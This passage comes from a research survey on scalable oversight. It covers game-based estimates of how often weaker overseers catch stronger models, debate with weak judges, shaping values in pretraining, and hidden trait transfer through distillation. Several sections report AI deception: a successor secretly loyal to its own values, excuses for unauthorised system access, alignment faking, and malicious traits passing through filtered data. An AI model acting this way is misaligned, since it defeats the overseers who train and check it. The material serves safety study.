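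In the model, the slope of the Guard's line determines how much a stronger overseer helps. Suppose an overseer and its target are evenly matched, and a developer replaces the overseer with one that has 400 more points of general ability. If the Guard's slope is 1, the overseer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 91%. If the slope is 0.1, the replacement adds only 40 points in the game, so the chance rises to 56%.

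A stronger overseer should therefore help in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but help little in Backdoor Code. A strong reviewer would still beat a weak attacker at Backdoor Code, but mostly because weak attackers write backdoors that don't work, so its wins are poor evidence that it would catch a weak model's one working backdoor. The gain can also depend on the material. In debates about BoolQ questions, the judges' scores stayed mostly flat too.

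Even where a stronger overseer brings a large gain, the gain should stop at the upper plateau. Results in the counting game reached that plateau, but the game is not an oversight task. For the four oversight games, the researchers assumed that the lines continue without a plateau, so their projections cannot show where a stronger overseer would stop improving.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors on a task for which the best possible accuracy could be calculated. Where perfect detection was possible, the models fell short by 39 percentage points on average, and the shortfall showed no clear relation to capability. With only nine models, though, the test could reliably detect only a large effect. A program of about 20 lines achieved the best possible result. Giving seven of the models a procedure to follow cut their average shortfall from 41 points to 16, so most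 of their shortfall came from not knowing what to compare.

### Nested oversight

In nested oversight, each newly trusted model oversees the next. Like Christiano's iterated amplification, it aims to extend oversight step by step. Engels and colleagues assume that every step must succeed, and they multiply the steps' chances of success together.

Small failure rates compound across generations. If each generation has a 90% chance of overseeing the next successfully, the chance of oversight succeeding five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 99% per generation, it is 95%. A 90% chance requires the overseer to lead its target by about 380 Elo points in the game, and a 99% chance requires about 800.

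Smaller steps make each generation easier to oversee but create more chances for failure. Which effect is larger depends on the overseer's lead over a target of the same general ability. In the following table, both slopes are 1 and the chain must cover 500 points of general ability. The last column uses the settings of an example from the paper.

| Number of steps | Chance of success if the overseer's lead at equal ability is 900 | Chance of success if that lead is 200 |
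|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 15% |
| 2 | 95% | 18% |
| 3 | 96% | 16% |
| 5 | 95% | 11% |

If the overseer starts with a lead of 900 points, a single jump of 500 leaves it 400 points ahead. Steps of 100 leave it 800 points ahead each time, for a success rate of 99% per generation. With a starting lead of 200, dividing the jump into five steps leaves the overseer only 100 points ahead each time. Its success rate is then 64% per generation, and oversight usually fails in at least one of the five.

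An overseer that leads an equally capable target by less than 800 points can't reach a 99% success rate however small the steps are, because even a successor with no extra ability would get past it more than 1% of the time. For games that strongly favour the overseer, the paper derives a best step size of about 174 points when both slopes are 1. When the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, a single step is best, because the overseer would probably lose the game at each additional step.

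Engels and colleagues then applied the calculation to the lines they had fitted, choosing the best number of steps for each game. For a target 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they estimate success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate rate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. The rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames are only coincidentally close to the 9% that the Elo formula gives for a 400-point deficit. That formula uses the gap in game scores, whereas the 400-point gap here is in general ability, which the fitted lines convert into game scores.

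The estimates are also extrapolations. The tested models ranged from about 1,100 to 1,380 points on Chatbot Arena, so no two were 400 points apart. A plateau just beyond that range could raise or lower the estimates, depending on which player reached it first.

The risk of failure accumulates over time as well as over generations. If a developer repeats the whole process once a year with a 10% chance of permanently losing control each time, the chance of still having control falls below half in the seventh year. With a 1% chance each time, that takes about 69 years. This calculation and the product over generations both assume the steps are independent, but a fault that one model passes to the next could weaken several checks at once.

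### Weak judges and stronger debaters

Of the four games, Debate has the most other research behind it. Engels and colleagues adapted their version from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which used weaker language models in place of human judges. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They usually assign the consultant the right answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant gets half the answers right.

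A more capable consultant can make a judge less accurate. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, including when they argued for the wrong answer. Debate might prevent this, because an equally capable opponent can point out flaws in an argument.

Whether debate helps a weak judge seems to depend on the judge's ability. *When does debate help a weak judge*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, found that in tests on code, logic and mathematics, debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Below that level, a judge may be unable to use even a good argument, much like a player on the lower plateau of the Elo model. The pairs where debate helped included Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. The gaps in these pairs are modest, so the results provide little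 evidence about judges far weaker than the debaters.

An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge* found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and that removing the later rebuttals made almost no difference. The researchers recommend checking beforehand that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and checking that the judge verifies the criticism instead of just believing it.

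An independent second look can help even without a difference in ability. In a test reported in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the critic and the judge were the same base model. With a simple prompt for the judge, debate still beat consultancy by 0.073 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The original prompt gave debate a larger advantage, partly because it made the judge too suspicious when it worked alone.

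These critics were trying to help, whereas one debater in Engels and colleagues' game argued for a wrong answer. A reader commented on *When does debate help a weak judge* that this was closer to an elaborate grading procedure than to a debate, and the researchers agreed that their version was not adversarial.

Rebuttals may matter more when the judge's verdicts train the model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a deliberately weakened judge saw a model's answer alone, the answer and an opponent's criticism, or the answer, the criticism and the model's reply. The full exchange kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longest and produced the most accurate model. That model was almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no reply, so a longer debate partly made up for a weaker overseer.

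Weak models may be poor stand-ins for human judges, at least in debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judged by human non-experts and by models ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.2. Debate led people to correct their judgments but did not do the same for the weaker models. By the study's measure, the gap in ability was widest for the humans and the small open models, yet the two groups responded differently, which a single score for general ability cannot capture.

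### Deferring to a model that is usually right

Consultants who argue for the wrong answer half the time are useful for experiments, but they are unlike the AI systems that people oversee in practice. An overseer usually knows that the model is right most of the time, and may also know its answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people under these more realistic conditions.

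In the first study, 192 participants answered difficult two-choice questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the second study, participants checked the model's long answers by researching online, and some also had the model's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

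Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well an overseer catches errors. If the model answers 100 questions and gets 75 right, a person who accepts every answer scores 75% and catches no errors. Someone who corrects 10 of the 25 errors but rejects 10 correct answers also scores 75%. An oversight method therefore has to score higher than accepting every answer, and researchers need to report separately how often it catches mistakes.

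Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more optimistic experiment from 2022, in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suggest that some of the success on these questions may have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, which becomes less common as models improve. In a chain of successor models, people could also defer more with each generation, because every model that passes its checks gives them more reason to expect the next one to pass.

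### From games to training a successor

The Houdinis in all four games were ordinary models told to play a part. Many were proprietary, so Engels and colleagues could not train them to be deceptive, and a model that had learned deception in training might be better at it. The roles were also fairly simple. The backdoors were often obvious to people, whereas real attacks can be spread over many files. In Wargames, stronger models used much the same strategies as weaker ones, which may be why they did not win more often. The narrator also put a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, apparently borrowed from a chatbot website, in 12% of the transcripts as someone for the AI to manipulate.

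The measure of general ability has problems too. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 411*, reported an investigation that found Chatbot Arena let a few favoured developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested as many as 27 in one month. Random errors in the scores would tend to make the fitted slopes too shallow, while selective publication could place some companies' models too high on the scale. Clark was still encouraged by the oversight results, and concluded that a weak overseer could manage a stronger model if the overseer could take many more actions. The games did not test this, since in Wargames, for example, both sides had five actions a month.

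The largest difference between a game and training is that training changes the model. An overseer that catches 91% of a model's deceptive answers scores well in a game. In training, it rewards the other 9%, and the model can learn to give more answers like those, as in the informed oversight problem. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* describes the same danger when a human or AI labeller ranks a confident falsehood above an honest answer. A measured win rate therefore describes the overseer's performance before the model has adapted to it, and may fall as training continues.

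Engels and colleagues suggest that future work could treat training as a game, for example by rating models on how well they supervise through weak labels, as in the experiments of Burns and colleagues. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production.

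## 2025 to 2026: raising a model while it is still weak

The overseers in Engels and colleagues' games faced models that had already finished training. Parents start much earlier, when the child knows less than they do and its character is still forming. Some AI researchers and a leading developmental psychologist have suggested that developers do the same. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A parent is more capable than a young child and sees through most of its mistakes.
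2. The parent can therefore correct the child accurately, and the corrections shape its character.
3. The child cannot yet resist correction or outgrow it.
4. The character lasts, so the child still behaves well as an adult, when the parent can no longer check.

The first three steps describe strong-to-weak supervision. Recursive self-improvement depends on the fourth, because once a model becomes the most capable, there is no stronger supervisor to oversee it.

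### Versions of the analogy

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed version in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They criticise developers for building a model's abilities in pretraining and adding values afterwards, which they compare to "putting lipstick on a pig". A clever prompt can get such a model to abandon its values, and well-meant fine-tuning can weaken them.

Aydin and colleagues would instead rewrite the pretraining text so that the model learns facts and values together. All of it would have the same narrator, "I". The text of *Moby Dick* would begin with the narrator sitting down to read the book, and a lesson on forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also teaches care for the land. The material would progress from simple definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption and then to hard dilemmas in medicine or law. They expect that a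 model raised this way would find it harder to use its skills against its values, because it would have learned both from the same point of view. They offer this as an idea to consider and report no experiment.

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed that alignment researchers learn from the parents, grandparents and preschool teachers who raise children. One question behind *Developing AI Like Raising Kids*, her conversation with the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang on the Human Centered podcast, is whether people should care for machines as they do for children.

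But Gopnik is talking about a fully intelligent, autonomous machine, and she doesn't think current models qualify. According to a John Templeton Foundation account of a talk she gave in 2026, she regards language models as a cultural technology, like printing or libraries, that recombines what people have already written. She would reconsider if an AI system explored the world and changed its mind based on what it found, all by itself, as a two-year-old does. On her view, choosing a current model's training text is more like stocking a library than raising a child.

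Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, is the primary author of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its model to have. She compares the work to discovering that your six-year-old is a kind of genius, and says you have to be honest because the child will see through anything else. She therefore prefers to give the model reasons for good behaviour, hoping that it will apply them in situations nobody foresaw. In an interview with Valentine (2026), *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, she argued that developers should at least teach models to be good in the way people teach each other. In her version, however, the child sees through the parent, so the parent has already lost some of the advantage that the first step of the argument relies on.

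In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reversed the roles of parent and child by comparing AI to a mother and people to her baby. He pointed to this relationship as the one familiar case of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one. People would depend on the AI's concern for them. A University of Chicago podcast on raising children in the age of AI discusses his wish for AI to have a maternal instinct. His proposal describes how people might live with a stronger system, but not how they would give it that instinct.

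### The predecessor as parent

Aydin and colleagues propose that an existing model rewrite the whole pretraining corpus, which contains trillions of words, too many for people to read, so that a new model learns only from this teacher. They describe the teacher as almost "reborn" in a student with the same knowledge and firmer values. They concede that the teacher's own values are easy to subvert, but point out that nobody would be trying to subvert them while it prepared the text. This addresses hostile users, but the teacher could still pass on faults that it shows without provocation, and the student would have no other text to learn from that might correct them.

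A new model starts with random weights, so for part of its training it is weaker than its finished predecessor. As an invented example, suppose the new model trains for 120 days with four times its predecessor's computing power, and better methods make each unit of computing 1.5 times as effective. The new model then has the equivalent of six times its predecessor's computing power, so it would catch up a sixth of the way through training, on day 20.

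| Day (illustrative) | The new model | What the predecessor can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Produces noise | Choose and rewrite the training text |
| 5 | Writes grammatical sentences but loses the thread | Test saved copies, though there is little behaviour to judge |
| 15 | Follows simple instructions, with obvious mistakes | Judge its answers from above and adjust the remaining text |
| 20 | Predicts text as well as its predecessor | Supervise from above only on tasks where it still leads |
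| 120 | Is well ahead and starts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Supervise mostly from below |

A bigger jump between generations shortens the period in which the new model is weaker than its predecessor. With twelve times the effective compute, the new model would catch up on day 10. The real period could be longer, because the predecessor has also been fine-tuned and the new model has not. The new model would also catch up at different times on different tasks.

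For most of this period, the new model shows little behaviour that its predecessor could correct. On day 5 it is still learning how sentences work, so it has no motive to correct, unlike a toddler who snatches a toy. The predecessor therefore has to shape the model mainly through the text it trains on, and the effect has to last through the remaining 100 days and everything that follows.

### An experiment on early training

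Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI in a model's pretraining affects how the model later behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a further 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality documents. The models differed only in what this text contained about AI:

- One model trained on ordinary web text.
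- Another trained on the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI.
- Two more trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the AI behaved badly, and in the other's it behaved well.

Existing language models wrote these documents as news articles, lectures, research papers, film plots and other formats. Each document explained why the AI had not taken the alternative action. In this sense, established models were already helping to raise a new, weaker one.

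The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its own successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification, or make one that is loyal to the AI's own values but appears faithful when evaluated. The artificial documents covered 2,671 scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether the models applied what they had learned to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

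On the covered scenarios, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the model trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. On the held-back scenarios, the rates were 40% and 6%, so the model trained with good examples had learned more than the particular cases in its documents. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text only slightly preferred the good option.

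Removing discussion of AI helped much less, leaving the rate of bad choices at 31% and 22%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained without such text knows little about high-stakes decisions, whereas the good examples often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

### What survived later training

The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same 2.15 million conversations and trained them to prefer the better reply in the same 270,000 pairs. They also trained versions that saw the artificial documents only late in pretraining. The next table gives the rate of bad choices on the covered scenarios. For the last column, the researchers told the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

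| Text about AI in pretraining | Before later training | After, without that instruction | After, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Good examples in the last 50 billion tokens | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Good examples in a short extra stage at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
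| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Bad examples in a short extra stage at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

Good examples throughout pretraining still gave a large advantage at the end, with 9.3% bad choices against 33.5%. The gap was about as wide on the held-back scenarios. But later training undid some of what the models had learned, especially when the good examples had come late. The model that saw them in the last 50 billion tokens went from 6.0% bad choices to 24.2% without the instruction. Tice and colleagues attribute such setbacks to a mismatch between the two stages, since the safety examples in later training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, not deception or the pursuit of power.

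A short stage at the very end of training, with about a tenth as many artificial documents, worked almost as well as good examples throughout. The results therefore do not support the idea that a model can be shaped only early in training. This is encouraging for developers, who could add the documents to a model they have already trained. It also weakens the case for the plan of Aydin and colleagues to instil values from the first token, which would require rewriting far more text.

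The models trained on bad examples seem to weaken the analogy further. The one that saw them throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the ordinary model, at 20.9% against 33.5%. This may be because a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it, as earlier research suggests. Bad examples that came at the end did lasting harm. Early training clearly matters, but predicting a model's eventual behaviour also requires knowing how it was trained afterwards.

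A model can also get a low score without this upbringing. OLMo-2 7B, an open model of about the same size from another developer, chose the bad option 7.7% of the time with the helpful-and-honest instruction, slightly less often than the best-raised model in the table. Its training differed in many ways, so the comparison does little to explain its low score. Still, the result means that a good score on these questions is weak evidence of deep-rooted values.

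The models hardly differed on a test of broad personality traits such as agreeableness and openness. Tice and colleagues also tried training on stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these worked much less well than the plainer documents. This is some evidence against Aydin and colleagues' proposal to teach values through narrative, although the stories also involved lower-stakes situations than the test did.

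The benefit survived further training on harmless material. But training on narrowly unsafe material, such as insecure code, can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment, and good examples in pretraining did not protect against it. Adding those examples also lowered average scores on tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The experiment used simple two-option questions and one training run per version. Most importantly, it left out reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, which the leading developers now rely on.

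### Values under pressure to succeed

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), expects values from pretraining to fail under this kind of reinforcement learning. If a developer takes a model whose reasoning seems generally well-intentioned and trains it hard to achieve very difficult objectives, the model can learn motivated reasoning, distorting its good-sounding thoughts as far as the goal requires.

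A made-up example shows how quickly this could happen. A model has learned not to enter a computer system without permission. Training then rewards it for each security task it completes. It completes 20% of tasks when it follows the rule, and 60% when it breaks the rule on the excuse that the owner would have agreed. At first it makes this excuse in 1% of attempts. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the excuse by the ratio of these success rates, the odds triple every round, and after five rounds the model makes the excuse in 71% of attempts.

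Better early training might cut the starting rate tenfold, to 0.1%. In this simple model, the excuse would then reach 69% after seven rounds instead of five. To stop the drift, the developer would have to penalise the excuse, which requires an overseer who can recognise it. By then the new model has probably become more capable than its predecessor, and the excuse refers to values that the predecessor taught it.

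Pachocki presents an argument but no measurements. He thinks recent security incidents involving a competitor's model were likely an example of what he describes. *Alignment Pretraining* cannot refute his argument, because its later training gave the models little to gain by abandoning their values. Tice and colleagues do cite some evidence against it from Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that language models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining, an effect that seems to grow with model size. But a tendency to revert after modest fine-tuning may not survive prolonged training with rewards.

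Tice and colleagues suggest another benefit of early training that Pachocki's argument doesn't refute. A model might acquire a wrong goal at the start of reinforcement learning, realise that it is in training, and pretend to be aligned so that the developers don't change the goal. A model that starts with values close to the intended ones may be less likely to acquire such a goal. Nobody has tested this yet, and they leave it to future work.

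The alternative is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually with another AI as judge. Pachocki thinks this works in the average case but is brittle in situations that training did not cover. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. OpenAI invests in both approaches and in combinations of them.

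### What a child is born with

Evolution gave children a tendency to become attached to their caregivers and to be upset by the distress of others, so parents do not have to create kindness from nothing. A model starts from random weights, which are much closer to Turing's blank notebook than a baby is. Pachocki warns that machine intelligence comes from such a different process that nobody can assume it generalises from principles as people do. A child who learns not to read her sister's diary will probably understand that letters are private too, but a model might learn only a rule about diaries.

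Defenders of the analogy can reply that a model inherits its dispositions from text. Anthropic makes a version of this point in its constitution, saying that Claude draws on human concepts by default because human writing played such a large part in its training. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, Gopnik rejects the opposition between nature and nurture, so she would probably not accept a neat division between what children inherit and what they learn.

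The reply works well for concepts. A pretrained model was certainly trained on text about privacy, and has probably learned that privacy applies to letters. But human writing describes cruelty as fully as kindness, and a model can learn both concepts without preferring either. The ordinary model in Tice and colleagues' study made bad choices 45% of the time, so it had inherited very little preference for good ones.

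### Rewriting the child

Unlike a parent, a developer can save a copy of a model every day, return to an earlier one, or try several upbringings and keep the best result. Defenders can fairly count this as an advantage, and Turing's plan for a child machine relied on it. *Alignment Pretraining* is a small example, in which each model took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip.

The same access makes the result less secure. An employer can offer an honest woman a bonus for cheating her customers, but can't alter her brain to make cheating seem fair to her. Reinforcement learning can change a model in roughly that way, whether or not the developer intends it.

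Aydin and colleagues propose binding values and skills so closely that training cannot remove one without damaging the other. If this worked, a developer who discovered that the predecessor had taught the wrong lesson, for example about when to deceive a user, would find that lesson just as hard to remove. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that a model with built-in values might adapt poorly to new roles, but they see this mainly as a commercial trade-off. In a chain of successors it is also a safety problem, because each generation is taught by a model whose own values may need correcting.

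### Children who reject what they were taught

Many children of conscientious parents grow up to reject what they learned at home. A society can usually cope with this. If one person in a hundred turns out dishonest, the other 99 can keep that person in check as colleagues, auditors and judges. But copies of a model all have the same weights, so if the upbringing fails in one copy, it has probably failed in all of them, including those working on the next model.

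The best reply is that good parents don't want complete obedience either. Under Askell's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A model that always obeyed its teachers would be as bad as the worst of them. On this view, it is a good outcome when a successor rejects one of its predecessor's mistakes.

But an overseer then has to tell whether a refusal is justified or the result of a failed upbringing, which is hard if the model understands the case better. Askell takes a cautious position, telling Valentine that models should be very responsive to human oversight "right now". Parents relax their control as a child earns their trust, but they can draw on years of everyday behaviour, while a developer has a few months and a set of tests that the model may recognise.

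A child can also appear to accept its parents' values while rejecting them. The journalist Sigal Samuel asked Askell whether the constitution shapes Claude's actual values or only the values Claude pretends to have. Askell replied that she wanted "more and better science" on the question. Aydin and colleagues defend early values more modestly, as one layer of protection among several rather than a complete solution to alignment.

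### A gap that keeps growing

Most children end up roughly as capable as their parents, so the parents can still argue with them as adults, and the police can arrest them if necessary. A line of AI successors has no such natural limit on capability. If each model had six times the effective compute of the one before, the fifth successor would have 7,776 times as much as the original. Even if people had raised the original model, its descendants would have raised the fifth successor.

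Defenders can answer that each parent model is only one generation behind its child, so people do not have to raise the fifth successor themselves. The plan then works only if every model wants to pass on the values it received and keeps those values through its own reinforcement learning.

Hinton's analogy of a mother and baby suggests another answer, that the gap can grow without limit if the stronger party cares about the weaker one. A baby gets what it needs without understanding its mother. But evolution instilled the mother's care, and developers would have to instil it in a model some other way and make it last through later training. A baby also has much less influence than an overseer would. It can alert its mother that something is wrong by crying, but it cannot point out a specific mistake, such as misreading the label on a medicine.

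Pachocki wants developers to slow down voluntarily until they have agreed on common safety standards. Smaller steps between generations would also keep each predecessor stronger than its successor for longer. If the new model in the illustrative timeline had twice its predecessor's effective compute instead of six times, it would match its predecessor on day 60 instead of day 20. It would then take about 13 generations to increase effective compute as much as five of the larger steps, and every handover would have to preserve the values.

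## 2025 to 2026: what a strong teacher passes on

A predecessor that trains its successor is the stronger model for only part of that training, while the teacher in distillation usually stays stronger throughout. Strong-to-weak supervision is already routine, because developers often release a model in several sizes and use the largest to train the smaller ones, which are cheaper to run. Experiments on it show how efficiently a strong teacher passes on its skills and what else the student can pick up along with them.

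### Copying answers and marking attempts

In the simplest method, the teacher answers many questions and the developer fine-tunes the student to reproduce the answers. The student sees only the situations that a strong model gets into. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it ends up in a situation it wasn't trained to handle. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner ends up in. Reinforcement learning is more like playing without a coach, because the student finds out whether it won but not which move lost the game.

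On-policy distillation adds the coach:

1. The student answers a question itself.
2. For each token of the answer, the teacher calculates how probable that token would have been if the teacher had been writing.
3. Training makes the student less likely to produce tokens that the teacher finds much less probable than the student does.

The penalty for a token is log₂(*s*/*t*), where *s* is the student's probability for it and *t* is the teacher's. If the student gave a token a 50% probability and the teacher gave it 5%, the penalty is log₂(0.5/0.05), or 3.3 bits. If the teacher gave it 80%, the penalty is −0.7 bits, which amounts to a reward. The expected penalty over the student's own text is called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero only when the two models' probabilities match.

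In one example, a small student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. A much larger teacher, which solved the problem correctly, heavily penalised the words that began the student's errors. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the earlier reasoning.

Thinking Machines describes this reward as "unhackable", because a low penalty always means behaviour that is desirable from the teacher's point of view. The student therefore has little to gain from exploiting what the teacher overlooks, unlike the plagiarist in the informed oversight problem. But the reward measures how closely the student matches the teacher, so a student with a perfect score has also learned the teacher's mistakes.

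Alibaba used both methods to train its smaller Qwen3 models, which the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) calls "strong-to-weak distillation". Six smaller models first learned from answers written by larger models. They then produced their own answers and learned to match the probabilities of one of two larger teachers. To test the second phase, the developers took an 8-billion-parameter model that had completed the first phase and continued its training in two ways, using only mathematics and code. The results include scores on a programming test and on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition.

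| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' answers only | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computing time, not counting the time needed to make the teacher. The developers also concluded that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of the 30 AIME 2024 problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3%, an increase of one problem, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged.

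By 2026, several developers had replaced the one large teacher with a group of specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained separate models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten of them to teach a single student through on-policy distillation. This entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage in the company's earlier process. According to *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), several recent frontier models use distillation from multiple teachers. Each teacher has to be stronger than the student only in its own subject, so this kind of strong-to-weak supervision can help build even a developer's best model.

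### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a language model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too, although its training data never mentioned them. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note that this effect, called subliminal learning, also occurs when the teacher writes computer code or step-by-step reasoning.

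Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, ran the experiment with a range of animals, mainly on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

1. They instructed the teacher to love an animal, such as the wolf, and to think about it all the time.
2. The teacher continued lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discarded every reply that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
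4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these replies, without the instruction about wolves.
5. They asked the student 50 questions about its preferences, such as its favourite animal, 100 times each.

The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Training on the numbers raised this to as much as 50.4%, and to 97.9% when the researchers trained and tested the student with an opening instruction that introduced it as ChatGPT instead of Qwen. When they tested that same student with the usual Qwen instruction, it mentioned wolves in only 0.9% of answers. An overseer that ran only this last test would have concluded that the student liked wolves less than before training.

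A stronger overseer could not have prevented the transfer by searching the data for mentions of wolves, because the filter had left only numbers. A preference for wolves is harmless, but *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that a student is also likely to inherit malicious traits from a teacher fine-tuned to have them. A developer could therefore distil a useful skill from a misaligned model, remove every suspicious example, and still pass on some of the misalignment.

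Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They fine-tuned their students with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Transfer was usually strongest with an intermediate number of additional weights, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the original weights. Some preferences, such as one for dolphins, did not transfer. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer in a small model when all its weights were trained, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

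### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves the student in the teacher's direction if both started from the same weights. A simplified model with one output shows why. Let the model's output for an input *x* be *w*·*x*, where *w* is its list of weights. Teacher and student start with the same *w*, and learning to prefer owls then changes the teacher's weights by Δ. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by Δ·*x*. One small training step to reduce this difference changes the student's weights by

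η(Δ·*x*)*x*,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ·[η(Δ·*x*)*x*] = η(Δ·*x*)²,

which cannot be negative because it is a square. The input can have nothing to do with owls, and the step will still not take the student away from the teacher. A real network is not linear, but it behaves roughly like this when the changes are small. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to owls, and the step may point in any direction. The result concerns only the direction of a step, so it does not tell a developer how much of a trait the student will acquire.

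Blank and colleagues looked for the trait inside the models by computing a steering vector, the average difference in the teacher's internal activity with and without the instruction to love an animal. When they removed this vector while the teacher was generating numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. When they added it to a model without the instruction, that model's numbers transmitted the preference. Preferences for animals whose vectors had no effect on the original model's answers did not transfer, so developers may be able to use the vectors to predict which traits will. Vectors from one model were much less useful for predicting another model's numbers, which fits the early finding that teacher and student must share a starting model.

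### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues found that a shared starting model strengthens transfer but isn't necessary for it. They used families of small open models that differ in known ways, such as their starting weights or the order of their training data. For each type of teacher and student pair, they counted how often a student of a biased teacher gave the favoured animal a higher probability than every student in a control group did, and measured the gain in those cases.

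| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows compare 160-million-parameter Pythia models. Transfer between different models was usually weak, although one student with different starting weights and data order gained 61 points. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

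On-policy distillation transferred the preference more consistently, reaching the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The student wrote the text itself, and the researchers screened out mentions of the animal, but the teacher still supplied a probability for every possible next token, including animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding animal names from the training signal greatly reduced transfer. Some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model, possibly because related words were still included. These results are worrying because developers increasingly use on-policy distillation. So far, however, the experiments between different models cover only small models and harmless preferences.

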